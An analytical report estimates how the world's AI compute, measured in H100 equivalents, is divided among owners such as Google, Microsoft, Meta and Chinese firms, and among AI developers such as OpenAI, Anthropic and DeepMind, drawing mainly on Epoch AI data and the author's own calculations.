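Smuggled and rented chips, which Epoch AI's figure for official Chinese owners leaves out, account for about 85% of the gap between 1.1 and 2.8 million (own calculation). Epoch AI and ChinaTalk nearly agree on the chips they both count, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk takes its numbers for Huawei and for Nvidia's legal sales largely from Epoch AI.

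Estimates of smuggling have to start from publicly known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, plus about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported from Nvidia but did not have in its data centers. The total is nearly 300,000 H100e, about half of it from one case in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling raises the estimate to about 530,000 H100e. This central estimate assumes that outsiders detect a quarter of diverted chips, but the plausible range is 10% to 80%.

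Epoch AI also makes an estimate from the buyers' side. It multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the chips each one probably sells, then allows for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is about 700,000 H100e. Combining its two estimates gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's figure is lower mostly because it makes different assumptions about which chips were smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI expects that about half were Blackwells. A single news story can also change such estimates substantially. The Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

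Rented compute is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and the hardest to estimate. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in foreign data centers without importing them. The most important example is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk adds up known projects like this, allows for undiscovered ones, and estimates a total of 0.6 to 1.8 million H100e. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

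Oracle owns the Johor chips and ByteDance uses them, so China's share depends on whether we count owners or users. If we add Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips to its official figure, Chinese owners have about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute brings Chinese use to about 2.8 million, or 14% (own calculations).

ChinaTalk's second article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, starts from demand instead. Nick Corvino estimates that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other uses need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running nonstop. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so he divides by a utilisation rate of 55%, which gives 431,000. Training adds about 128,000, for a minimum of roughly 558,000 H100e. He then assumes that only 20% of China's fleet is operating at any moment, and dividing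 by that gives 2.8 million.

This is very close to the count of chips, and the two authors say they didn't compare results until both had finished. Still, the match is weak evidence. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share of the fleet in operation, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million H100e (own calculation). The 20% also seems low for a country short of AI chips, because the earlier step already accounts for idle time on the chips that serve users. It implies that four fifths of the fleet is in reserve, in transit, between training runs or not yet fully online. Corvino also warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

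H100e can also understate how well China's chips perform in practice. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. These count as only 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk thinks the H20 may beat the H100 at inference because it has so much memory bandwidth. H100e may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, since ChinaTalk doubts that they reach their advertised speeds.

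The Chinese case suggests that the estimate of the world total is much more reliable than the estimates of how much each owner has. Moving a million H100e from "other owners" to China nearly doubles China's official share but doesn't change the total. Only chips from makers that Epoch AI doesn't track can raise the total, and China seems to have few of those.

### Common errors

Many sources call both running chips and sold chips "capacity", so it is easy to divide one by the other by mistake. For example, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes cumulative sales as "global computing capacity". Google had bought about 5 million H100e by the end of 2025, and with a lag of one quarter, about 4 million of these were running. Its share is 25% whether we divide 5 million by the 20 million sold worldwide or 4 million by the 16 million running.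 Dividing the 5 million Google bought by the 16 million running worldwide wrongly gives 31%.

Comparing figures from different dates can also distort a company's share. Epoch AI published a total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, but a few months later its figure for the end of 2025 was 20 million. The January total probably stopped around October, because Nvidia's latest results at the time ended there. By mid-2026, the total was about 31 million. A company with 3 million H100e running in mid-2026 would have 12% of the 25 million then running, but 19% of the 16 million running at the end of 2025 (own calculation). Epoch AI also revises its past estimates, as it did for Amazon. *AI chips* lists an update to the sales data on November 24, 2026, so it is safest to take every figure in a comparison from the same version.

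Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a list of large sites, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. A company with a quarter of the compute on the list and none elsewhere would therefore have only 11% of the world total (own calculation). Such a list overstates the share of companies like SpaceX, which keeps nearly all its chips at a few enormous sites, relative to cloud companies that spread theirs across many smaller ones. Its total also rises whenever researchers add a site that was already running, so some of its growth may not reflect growth in the world's compute.

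## Estimating what the largest owners hold

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign to an owner because, through 2025, each company owned all the chips of its own design, including the ones it rented to customers. Nvidia's chips made up about two thirds of the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. They are harder to assign because Nvidia does not publish how much each customer buys. It does tell investors roughly how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, so Epoch AI starts with the group's total and divides it among the companies.

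### Dividing up Nvidia's sales

For three quarters in a row, ending in July 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers brought in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI takes these providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta had no cloud business, so its purchases are not included in that half, and adding them would bring the five hyperscalers' share to around 60%. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia instead reported the share from its "top five cloud providers and hyperscalers", which was slightly over 50%. This figure includes Meta, so the five companies' share had fallen by several percentage points.

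Hyperscalers buy many of their chips through server makers such as Dell and Foxconn. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's statements cover these indirect purchases too. This seems reasonable because Nvidia sells so much through intermediaries that hyperscalers could hardly account for half of its direct sales. If the assumption were wrong, hyperscalers would own more than Epoch AI estimates.

Epoch AI divides the total among companies using two outside estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI scales Omdia's counts to total 45% of Nvidia's revenue, so that they are comparable with Bloomberg's figures. It then averages the two sources and divides by 0.88,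 because data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

| Company | Bloomberg, January 2025 (total revenue) | Omdia, 2024, rescaled (total revenue) | Epoch AI, 2024 (data-center revenue) | Epoch AI, 2025 (data-center revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
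| Oracle | no estimate | 4.7% | 5% | 7–8% |

The analysts' estimates agree fairly well but stop around the start of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so the most important year has the least coverage. For 2025, Epoch AI looks for shares that fit both Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital expenditure. The 2024 shares of Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to only 37%. Even with Oracle, the four cloud companies would fall well short of the 50% that Nvidia reported for most of 2025, so Epoch AI raises the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle. The rounded results for the four still add up to only 46–47%, at the low end of the range consistent with Nvidia's statements (own calculation).

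Epoch AI makes two corrections when it turns revenue shares into chips. American hyperscalers have no use for the slower models that Nvidia designed for China, so it divides only the remaining chips. Hyperscalers also get better prices. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5–10% less for a server than smaller cloud companies do. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the average price is (1 − h × d) times the full price, while hyperscalers pay (1 − d) times the full price. Compared with a dollar spent at the average price, a hyperscaler's dollar therefore buys more chips by a factor of

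(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d).

With h at 50%, the factor is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

### Checking the shares against capex

Microsoft and Meta get most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so their capex is a useful check on these shares. The relevant ratio for Meta is

Nvidia's part of Meta's capex = Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue × that revenue ÷ Meta's capex.

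If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue is fixed at 11%, the ratio of Meta's Nvidia spending to its capex rises quickly through 2023 and reaches about 30% in 2024, as expected for a company turning towards AI. The ratio then falls in 2025, because Meta's capex grew faster than Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI considers this fall implausible, since AI was presumably the main reason Meta's capex grew. If Meta's share rises to 13–14%, the ratio increases slightly in 2025 instead, so Epoch AI uses about 13%. Shares of 11% and 13% correspond to roughly $22 billion and $26 billion of Nvidia equipment in 2025, out of Meta's total capex of $72 billion (own calculation).

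This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A company may pay for land and buildings well before it buys the chips to fill them, so Nvidia's share of its capex can fall for a year even if AI accounts for all the growth. Epoch AI also worked in the other direction and estimated each company's spending on Nvidia equipment from its capex, which gave 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which would have been about 12.5% of Nvidia's Hopper sales, but it never confirmed that it had done so.

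The choice makes little difference to Meta's share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta acquired about 1.24 million H100e of Nvidia chips during 2025. If Meta had accounted for 11% of Nvidia's revenue instead of 13%, it would have acquired about 1.05 million, and its share of the world total would have been 10.6% instead of 11.6% (own calculation).

Oracle spent about $35 billion on capex in the four quarters to November 2025, half as much as Meta spent in 2025. Based on capex alone, Oracle would account for about 6% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. But Oracle leases its data centers and says the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment, so Epoch AI raises the estimate to 7–8%. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. About half that amount was running by September at the Stargate site in Abilene, Oracle's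 largest project. That proportion seems plausible, since OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer but Oracle also has others, such as ByteDance.

### Google and Amazon

The capex check is much weaker for Google and Amazon. Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler, but a large minority of its capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google's capex was about $90 billion in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta's. Google paid $12–13 billion for TPU chips alone, and the servers and buildings for them probably cost several times as much. Google could therefore have bought fewer Nvidia chips than Meta, as the analysts estimate, despite spending more in total, but its capex is not enough to work out how many it bought.

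News reports give a rough lower limit. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. An order of that size is about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the year. Some of these orders were delayed or canceled because the racks overheated, though the companies presumably bought other Nvidia chips. Epoch AI mostly rules out a share of 5% or less for either Google or Amazon, and considers 15% unlikely because it would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

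Even these extremes would not change Google's share of the world's AI compute much. If Google accounted for 9% of Nvidia's revenue, it acquired about 0.8 million H100e of Nvidia chips in 2025. At 5%, it would have acquired about 0.44 million, and at 15%, about 1.3 million. Its share of the world's AI compute would be about 23% in the low case and 28% in the high case, compared with 25% in the central estimate (own calculation).

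Most of Google's compute is in its own chips, and the main uncertainty about them is which TPU models Google bought. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than Epoch AI had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only about 5% but their total compute by 36%. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amounted to 3.73 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 3.07 to 4.55 million. This estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue, so it doesn't depend on how Epoch AI divides up Nvidia's sales.

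For Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI now relies on the company's disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, or 0.92 million H100e. That total must also cover the data centers Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these, the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, half of Amazon's total. Epoch AI's higher estimate from before the disclosure would have put Amazon ahead of Meta (own calculation).

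### The results for the end of 2025

Google was the largest owner, with 4.98 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total. It led because of its TPUs. Its Nvidia chips alone, at 1.23 million H100e, would have put it well behind Microsoft and Meta. Meta had 2.31 million H100e, including 0.46 million from AMD.

The totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in the table below are own calculations, based on Epoch AI's estimates for Meta and each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. Meta had 0.60 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, when its share was about 11%, and added 1.24 million in 2025, when it was about 13%. Microsoft's share was about 21% in both periods, which gives

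0.60 × 21/11 + 1.24 × 21/13 = 3.15 million H100e.

AMD chips add roughly 0.27 million H100e to Microsoft's total, assuming Microsoft bought three for every five that Meta bought, as Omdia estimated for 2024. The calculation for Oracle is similar, and Amazon's total includes its Trainium2 chips. For Google's Nvidia chips, the same method gives 1.30 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.23 million.

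| Owner | AI compute, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | 25% |
| Microsoft (own calculation) | 3.4 million | not available | 17% |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | 12% |
| Amazon (own calculation) | 2.2 million | not available | 11% |
| Oracle (own calculation) | 1.1 million | not available | 5% |

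These figures add up to 14 million H100e, or 70% of the world total, close to the 71% that Epoch AI reports for the five companies. Meta and Amazon are too close to rank with confidence. Microsoft would have been the largest owner only if it had at least 25% more compute than the table shows and Google was at the bottom of its range.

Two companies' ranges can overlap even when one company probably holds more. The range for Google's Nvidia chips reaches 1.58 million H100e, while Meta's begins at 1.42 million. Epoch AI explains that part of each range comes from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If Nvidia sold more than Epoch AI thinks, both companies probably have more, and Meta probably stays ahead. This reasoning does not apply when comparing Microsoft's mostly Nvidia fleet with Google's TPUs, because an error in one estimate does not make a similar error in the other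 more likely.

The five hyperscalers' combined share was 63% in early 2024, so it grew by eight percentage points in less than two years. Some of the increase may come from gaps in the data, because Epoch AI's count leaves out TPUs from before 2023, which would have made up a larger part of the total in early 2024 than at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter gave lower shares, about two thirds at the end of 2025 and 60% at the start of 2024. The difference is probably due to an error that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which made the world total about 1 million H100e too large. Dividing the five companies' 14.2 million H100e by the uncorrected total of 21 million, instead of 20 million, gives 68% (own calculation).

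### Smaller owners

Estimates for some smaller owners are more direct. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts that year, or about 1,470 watts per GPU. Epoch AI used this ratio, and similar ones for newer chips, to convert the 850 megawatts that CoreWeave reported for the end of 2025 into about 497,000 GPUs. At typical rental prices, those GPUs would have earned about $4.9 billion during 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Including chips waiting for installation, CoreWeave owned about 4% of the world's AI compute.

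SpaceX's two Colossus data centers near Memphis had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or just under 3% of the world total. Epoch AI derives this from what is running at the sites, so it may miss chips that had arrived but weren't yet installed. By mid-2026, the two sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e. That was about 6% of the 25 million then running worldwide, assuming a deployment lag of one quarter (own calculation).

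No other company is likely to have a fleet close to the size of Google's. Everyone outside the five hyperscalers holds about 5.8 million H100e in total. After subtracting the chips held by CoreWeave and SpaceX, official and smuggled chips in China, and the 120,000 H100e that Tesla reported, about 2.5 million remain (own calculation). Dozens of smaller cloud companies hold these, along with research institutions and businesses that buy their own chips. The remainder also includes chips in many "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for data centers that governments outside the US support. These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, but private companies own most of them.

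### How far Google is from half

At the end of 2025, Google had about a third as much AI compute as all other owners combined, who held about 15 million H100e. Doubling its share to half of the world total would therefore have required Google to triple its compute, even if nobody else had bought another chip. Google and Microsoft, the two largest owners, together had only about 42%, so a majority would have required the three largest combined (own calculations).

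The uncertainty about the size of Google's fleet does not change this conclusion. If everyone else's compute stays at the central estimate, Google's share is 22% at the bottom of the 90% range for its fleet and 28% at the top. Another revision to the TPU estimate as large as the one in January 2026 would raise Google's share to about 30%. To hold half of the world total, Google would have needed a TPU fleet 3.7 times as large as Epoch AI estimates (own calculations).

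Several errors in the same direction could matter more. If Google's TPUs were at the top of their range and all of Nvidia's sales were a third lower than Epoch AI estimates, Google would have about 5.4 million H100e out of 16.5 million, or 33% (own calculation). Such a large error about Nvidia is very unlikely, because Nvidia's own sales figures imply slightly more compute than Epoch AI estimates.

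Google's share would probably be smaller if measured by the Inference Performance Index instead of H100e. This is because all chips outside Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including TPUs, provided only about 27% of the world's inference capacity in mid-2026. Google also owns Blackwell chips, but far too few to bring its share to half.

During 2025, Google's fleet grew by a factor of 3.7, from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e, while Meta's grew by a factor of 2.8. The world total at the end of 2024 was probably 6 to 7 million H100e, judging from the growth of quarterly sales, so Google's share rose from roughly a fifth to a quarter over the year (own rough calculation).

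Epoch AI's published ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, but newer sales figures give some idea of what happened next. TPUs made up about 22% of the AI compute that chip makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. If total sales followed their usual trend, they came to about 8 million H100e that quarter, and TPUs made up about 25% of them (own calculation). This modest gain does not suggest that Google is close to doubling its share.

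Google no longer owns all new TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 TPUv7 chips, or 10–20% of the TPUs it expects Broadcom to make that year. That would be about 1.4 million H100e (own calculation), more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. SiliconANGLE reported that Broadcom was already delivering TPUs to Anthropic when it discussed its third-quarter results.

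It is less clear who will own them. Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance computing capacity for Anthropic and OpenAI, and closed a first $35 billion round for Anthropic's gigawatt in June 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Depending on the contracts, the chips could legally belong to Anthropic, the investors or a company they set up together. Under Epoch AI's informal definition of ownership, they would probably count as Anthropic's. Epoch AI could assign every TPU to Google through 2025, but doing so from 2026 on would overstate Google's share in any of these cases.

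## Estimating what each AI developer uses

Ownership figures show how much compute Google and Meta have, but not how much their AI divisions use, and they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely. No developer publishes a full list of its chips, so Epoch AI starts from whatever the company or its parent has disclosed. It uses power capacity for OpenAI, cloud spending for Anthropic in 2024, and the parent company's fleet for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. It counts rented chips as used even when they are idle.

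Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the 90% ranges come from the same kind of simulation as those for chip sales and run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. Some input ranges are based on good evidence, but others are mostly guesswork.

### From power to chips: OpenAI

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time. Epoch AI converts its power figures into H100e as follows (the last row is an own calculation):

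| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Estimated compute | 103,000 H100e | 384,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e |
| H100e per megawatt | about 515 | about 640 | about 920 |

No single conversion factor works for all three years, because it depends on which chips OpenAI had. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that old chips stay in the fleet and that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling shortly before. By the end of 2025, this gives about 1.48 chips of the older Hopper generation for every Blackwell chip. With server and network overheads, a Hopper chip draws about 1,453 watts of IT power and a Blackwell chip about 2,090 watts, and the Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100e. For each group of 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell, then:

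power = 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts

compute = 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e

compute per megawatt = 4.01 ÷ 0.00424 = about 945 H100e.

Epoch AI raises OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW to 1.95 GW, because it thinks the figure is a little more likely to be too low than too high. Multiplying 1,950 megawatts by 945 H100e per megawatt gives 1.84 million H100e (own calculation). The full model gives 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older A100 chips, which do much less computation per watt.

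The 90% range for the result is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay at their central values. The figures in the last column are our own calculations, except in the first row.

| Assumption | Central value | Range considered | OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gigawatts measure | IT power | 10% chance of facility power | Just over 1 million H100e if facility power |
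| Accuracy of OpenAI's figure | 1.04 times the stated power | 0.90–1.20 | 1.5–2.0 million |
| Deployment lag | One quarter | Half a quarter to two quarters | 2.0–1.4 million |
| Overhead from servers to IT power | 1.14 | 1.00–1.35 | 2.0–1.5 million |
| Rounding | None | 34 megawatts either way | 1.71–1.77 million |

The first assumption, whether the quoted figure means IT power or facility power, matters most. Epoch AI gives facility power only a 10% chance, because technology companies usually quote IT power and because it finds the result for facility power surprisingly low.

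The deployment lag affects OpenAI's estimate because Nvidia's sales were moving quickly from Hopper to Blackwell. If chips take longer to install, more of the 1.3 GW that OpenAI added in 2025 must have been Hoppers, which provide less compute for the same power. A longer lag also reduces the world total, which partly offsets the effect on OpenAI's share. With a two-quarter lag, OpenAI would have had about 1.45 million of 12 million H100e, or 12%. If its fleet were kept at 1.74 million, the share would be 14.5% (own calculation).

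### From spending to chips: Anthropic in 2024

A developer that rents its chips pays for them by the hour, directly or through a longer contract. Its fleet can therefore be estimated from its bill:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours).

The spending rate has to describe the date in question, not the whole year. Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, according to reporting by The Information. Its fleet grew throughout 2024, so $2.5 billion is too low for the end of that year. If spending grows smoothly by a factor k each year, the yearly rate at the end of the first year is

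first year's total × k ln k ÷ (k − 1).

With k at 2.7, this gives about $4 billion (own calculation), which matches Epoch AI's simple estimate. But a company could instead add most of its compute late in the second year, which would mean it was spending less at the start. Epoch AI considers this somewhat more likely and uses $3.58 billion.

The price is harder to pin down. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, because it signed longer contracts and rented cheaper Google and Amazon chips. On the other hand, its bill may include costs other than chips. Epoch AI settles on $1.95, with a range of $1.51 to $2.52, so

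$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100e.

The 90% range is 145,000 to 298,000.

OpenAI provides a good test of this method because figures for both its power and its spending are available. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. For the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e (range 1.14 to 2.41 million), which is 6% below the estimate from power. The match is worse for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000, though the ranges overlap.

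The close match for 2025 also suggests that OpenAI's gigawatt figures don't measure facility power. If they did, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, which is below the range estimated from spending. Epoch AI still prefers the power estimate because the power figures, unlike the spending figures, describe a particular date.

### Why Anthropic's power and spending disagreed in 2025

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 mainly from power. It starts from the 1.4 GW figure in OpenAI's memo to investors, but allows for a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 GW because OpenAI was describing a competitor.

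Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and Epoch AI assigns the Nvidia chips and Google TPUs 977. If Trainium2 chips drew 52% of the power, the average was about 860 H100e per megawatt, which gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Amazon's data centers provide some independent evidence of Anthropic's compute. At the end of 2025, the Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier came to about 470,000 H100e, and a Mississippi campus that Anthropic probably also uses had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

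Anthropic had 74% of OpenAI's power but only 42% of its cloud spending, so its fleet seemed much smaller when judged by spending. Epoch AI suggests late growth in Anthropic's fleet, cheaper chips and a difference in accounting as possible explanations. Less efficient chips could also explain part of the gap, because they would give Anthropic less compute for the same power.

Anthropic has since published accounts that make it possible to test these explanations. They are in its prospectus, the description of its business and finances that it had to file before selling shares to the public. It published the first version on October 26, 2026 and an amended one on November 2. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to an earlier draft described in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision,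 surging costs* (2026). The 2025 figure is 8% more than the $6.8 billion reported earlier, well within the 20% error Epoch AI had allowed for.

The half-year totals in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the 2026 third-quarter and nine-month figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company. The other quarters and all the yearly rates are this report's calculations from those figures. The result for the second quarter of 2026 agrees with the $5.6 billion that FutureSearch reported.

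| Period | Spending on compute and infrastructure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.95 billion | $11.8 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | $39 billion |

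Timing explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic did 40% of its 2025 spending in the last quarter. On December 31 it was spending about $12.7 billion a year, taking the midpoint of the rates for the quarters on either side. OpenAI was spending about $24 billion a year on that date, according to the formula for smooth growth. Anthropic's rate was therefore about 52% of OpenAI's, instead of 42% (own calculations).

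Cheaper chips can explain the rest. At $12.7 billion a year, 1.19 million H100e cost Anthropic about $1.22 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI paid about $1.60 (own calculation). A discount of about a quarter is plausible because Anthropic rents so many Trainium2 chips and TPUs. Both ends of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic seem less likely. With 1.72 million H100e, Anthropic would have paid only $0.84 per H100e-hour, close to what Google's own TPUs probably cost Google. With 842,000, it would have paid $1.72, more than OpenAI paid for its more expensive Nvidia chips.

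The accounts also provide a check on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024. If Anthropic's spending grew smoothly through the two halves of 2025, it started that year at a rate of about $3.1 billion a year. At the same price of $1.95 an hour, that would have paid for about 180,000 H100e, a little less than Epoch AI's 209,000 but well within its range (own calculation).

### From the parent's fleet: Google DeepMind and Meta

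DeepMind doesn't rent its chips at market prices or report its own power use, so neither method works well for it. The alternative is to start with all the chips its parent owns:

division's compute = parent's fleet × share in operation × division's share.

Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of these were running, or 3.42 million. It then splits Google's compute in half, because Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that Google Cloud used about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025. DeepMind uses part of each half:

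DeepMind's share = 50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

3.42 million × 46% = about 1.58 million H100e.

The 35% and 57% are guesses, although Epoch AI has some evidence for them. DeepMind's part of the cloud half is mostly Gemini models running for business customers. Anthropic probably sold more to businesses than Google did, and it used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. Google's business customers therefore probably used less than 1 million H100e for Gemini, which is less than about 60% of the cloud half (own calculation).

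To estimate how much of the internal half DeepMind uses, Epoch AI looks at Google's research spending. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", mainly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute. DeepMind's compute is also much cheaper, probably less than $1 per H100e-hour, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If half of Alphabet's figure went to compute, DeepMind would have had over 1 million H100e for research alone. Epoch AI suspects this is too high, but it still suggests that DeepMind uses a large part of the internal half.

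SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because it amounts to about 80% of the internal half (own calculation), leaving 20% of that half for Gemini's consumer products, advertising, search, maps and everything else. It's also unclear whether Ashkenazi was measuring compute in operations, power or money.

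The estimate also depends on the share of compute in operation. If 4 million of Google's H100e were running, as a lag of exactly one quarter would imply, the same 46% share would give DeepMind 1.84 million, more than OpenAI (own calculation).

Meta's fleet was smaller, at 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the running compute, or about 890,000 H100e, to Meta Superintelligence Labs, but calls this share "pretty rough". Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 said that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommendation systems. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the AI division.

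Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital expenditure (capex) that year would go to its core business, but we can't infer much from this about how it divided its AI chips. For example, if Meta spent 51% of its capex on the core business, including 30% on things unrelated to AI, recommendation systems would have taken the other 21%. That is only 30% of the capex spent on AI, so the AI division could have had the remaining 70%. Epoch AI considers anything from 33% to 80% plausible for the AI division's share.

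Meta had also signed contracts to rent compute from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and the cloud company Nebius. These were worth perhaps $7–8 billion a year in total, but most of the capacity had not arrived by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Meta was spending about $1.1 billion a year at $1.34 per H100e-hour, which gives 91,000 H100e. It also allows a 25% chance that Meta was not renting anything yet. The combined median for Meta's AI division is 996,000 H100e.

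### The five developers at the end of 2025

Estimating compute for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) requires none of these methods, because SpaceX has disclosed most of SpaceXAI's chips. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Blackwell chips. These total 554,000 H100e. SpaceXAI probably also rented some chips from cloud companies such as Oracle. The main uncertainty is whether another 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were running by December 31. Epoch AI gave a total of 615,000 H100e when it introduced its estimates, but its methodology page gives 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

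The shares in the table are own calculations and assume that 16 million H100e were running worldwide.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Share across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 8–14% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 6–16% |
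| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 5–11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 4–10% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 3–4% |

No developer used close to half of the world total. DeepMind has the widest range, but even at the top of that range it would have used only about 16%. By the central estimates, Anthropic's compute use grew the fastest, by a factor of 5.7 in a year, compared with 4.5 for OpenAI and 3.0 for SpaceXAI (own calculation). The growth factors for DeepMind and Meta are less reliable because Epoch AI had even less evidence about how their parents divided their chips in 2024.

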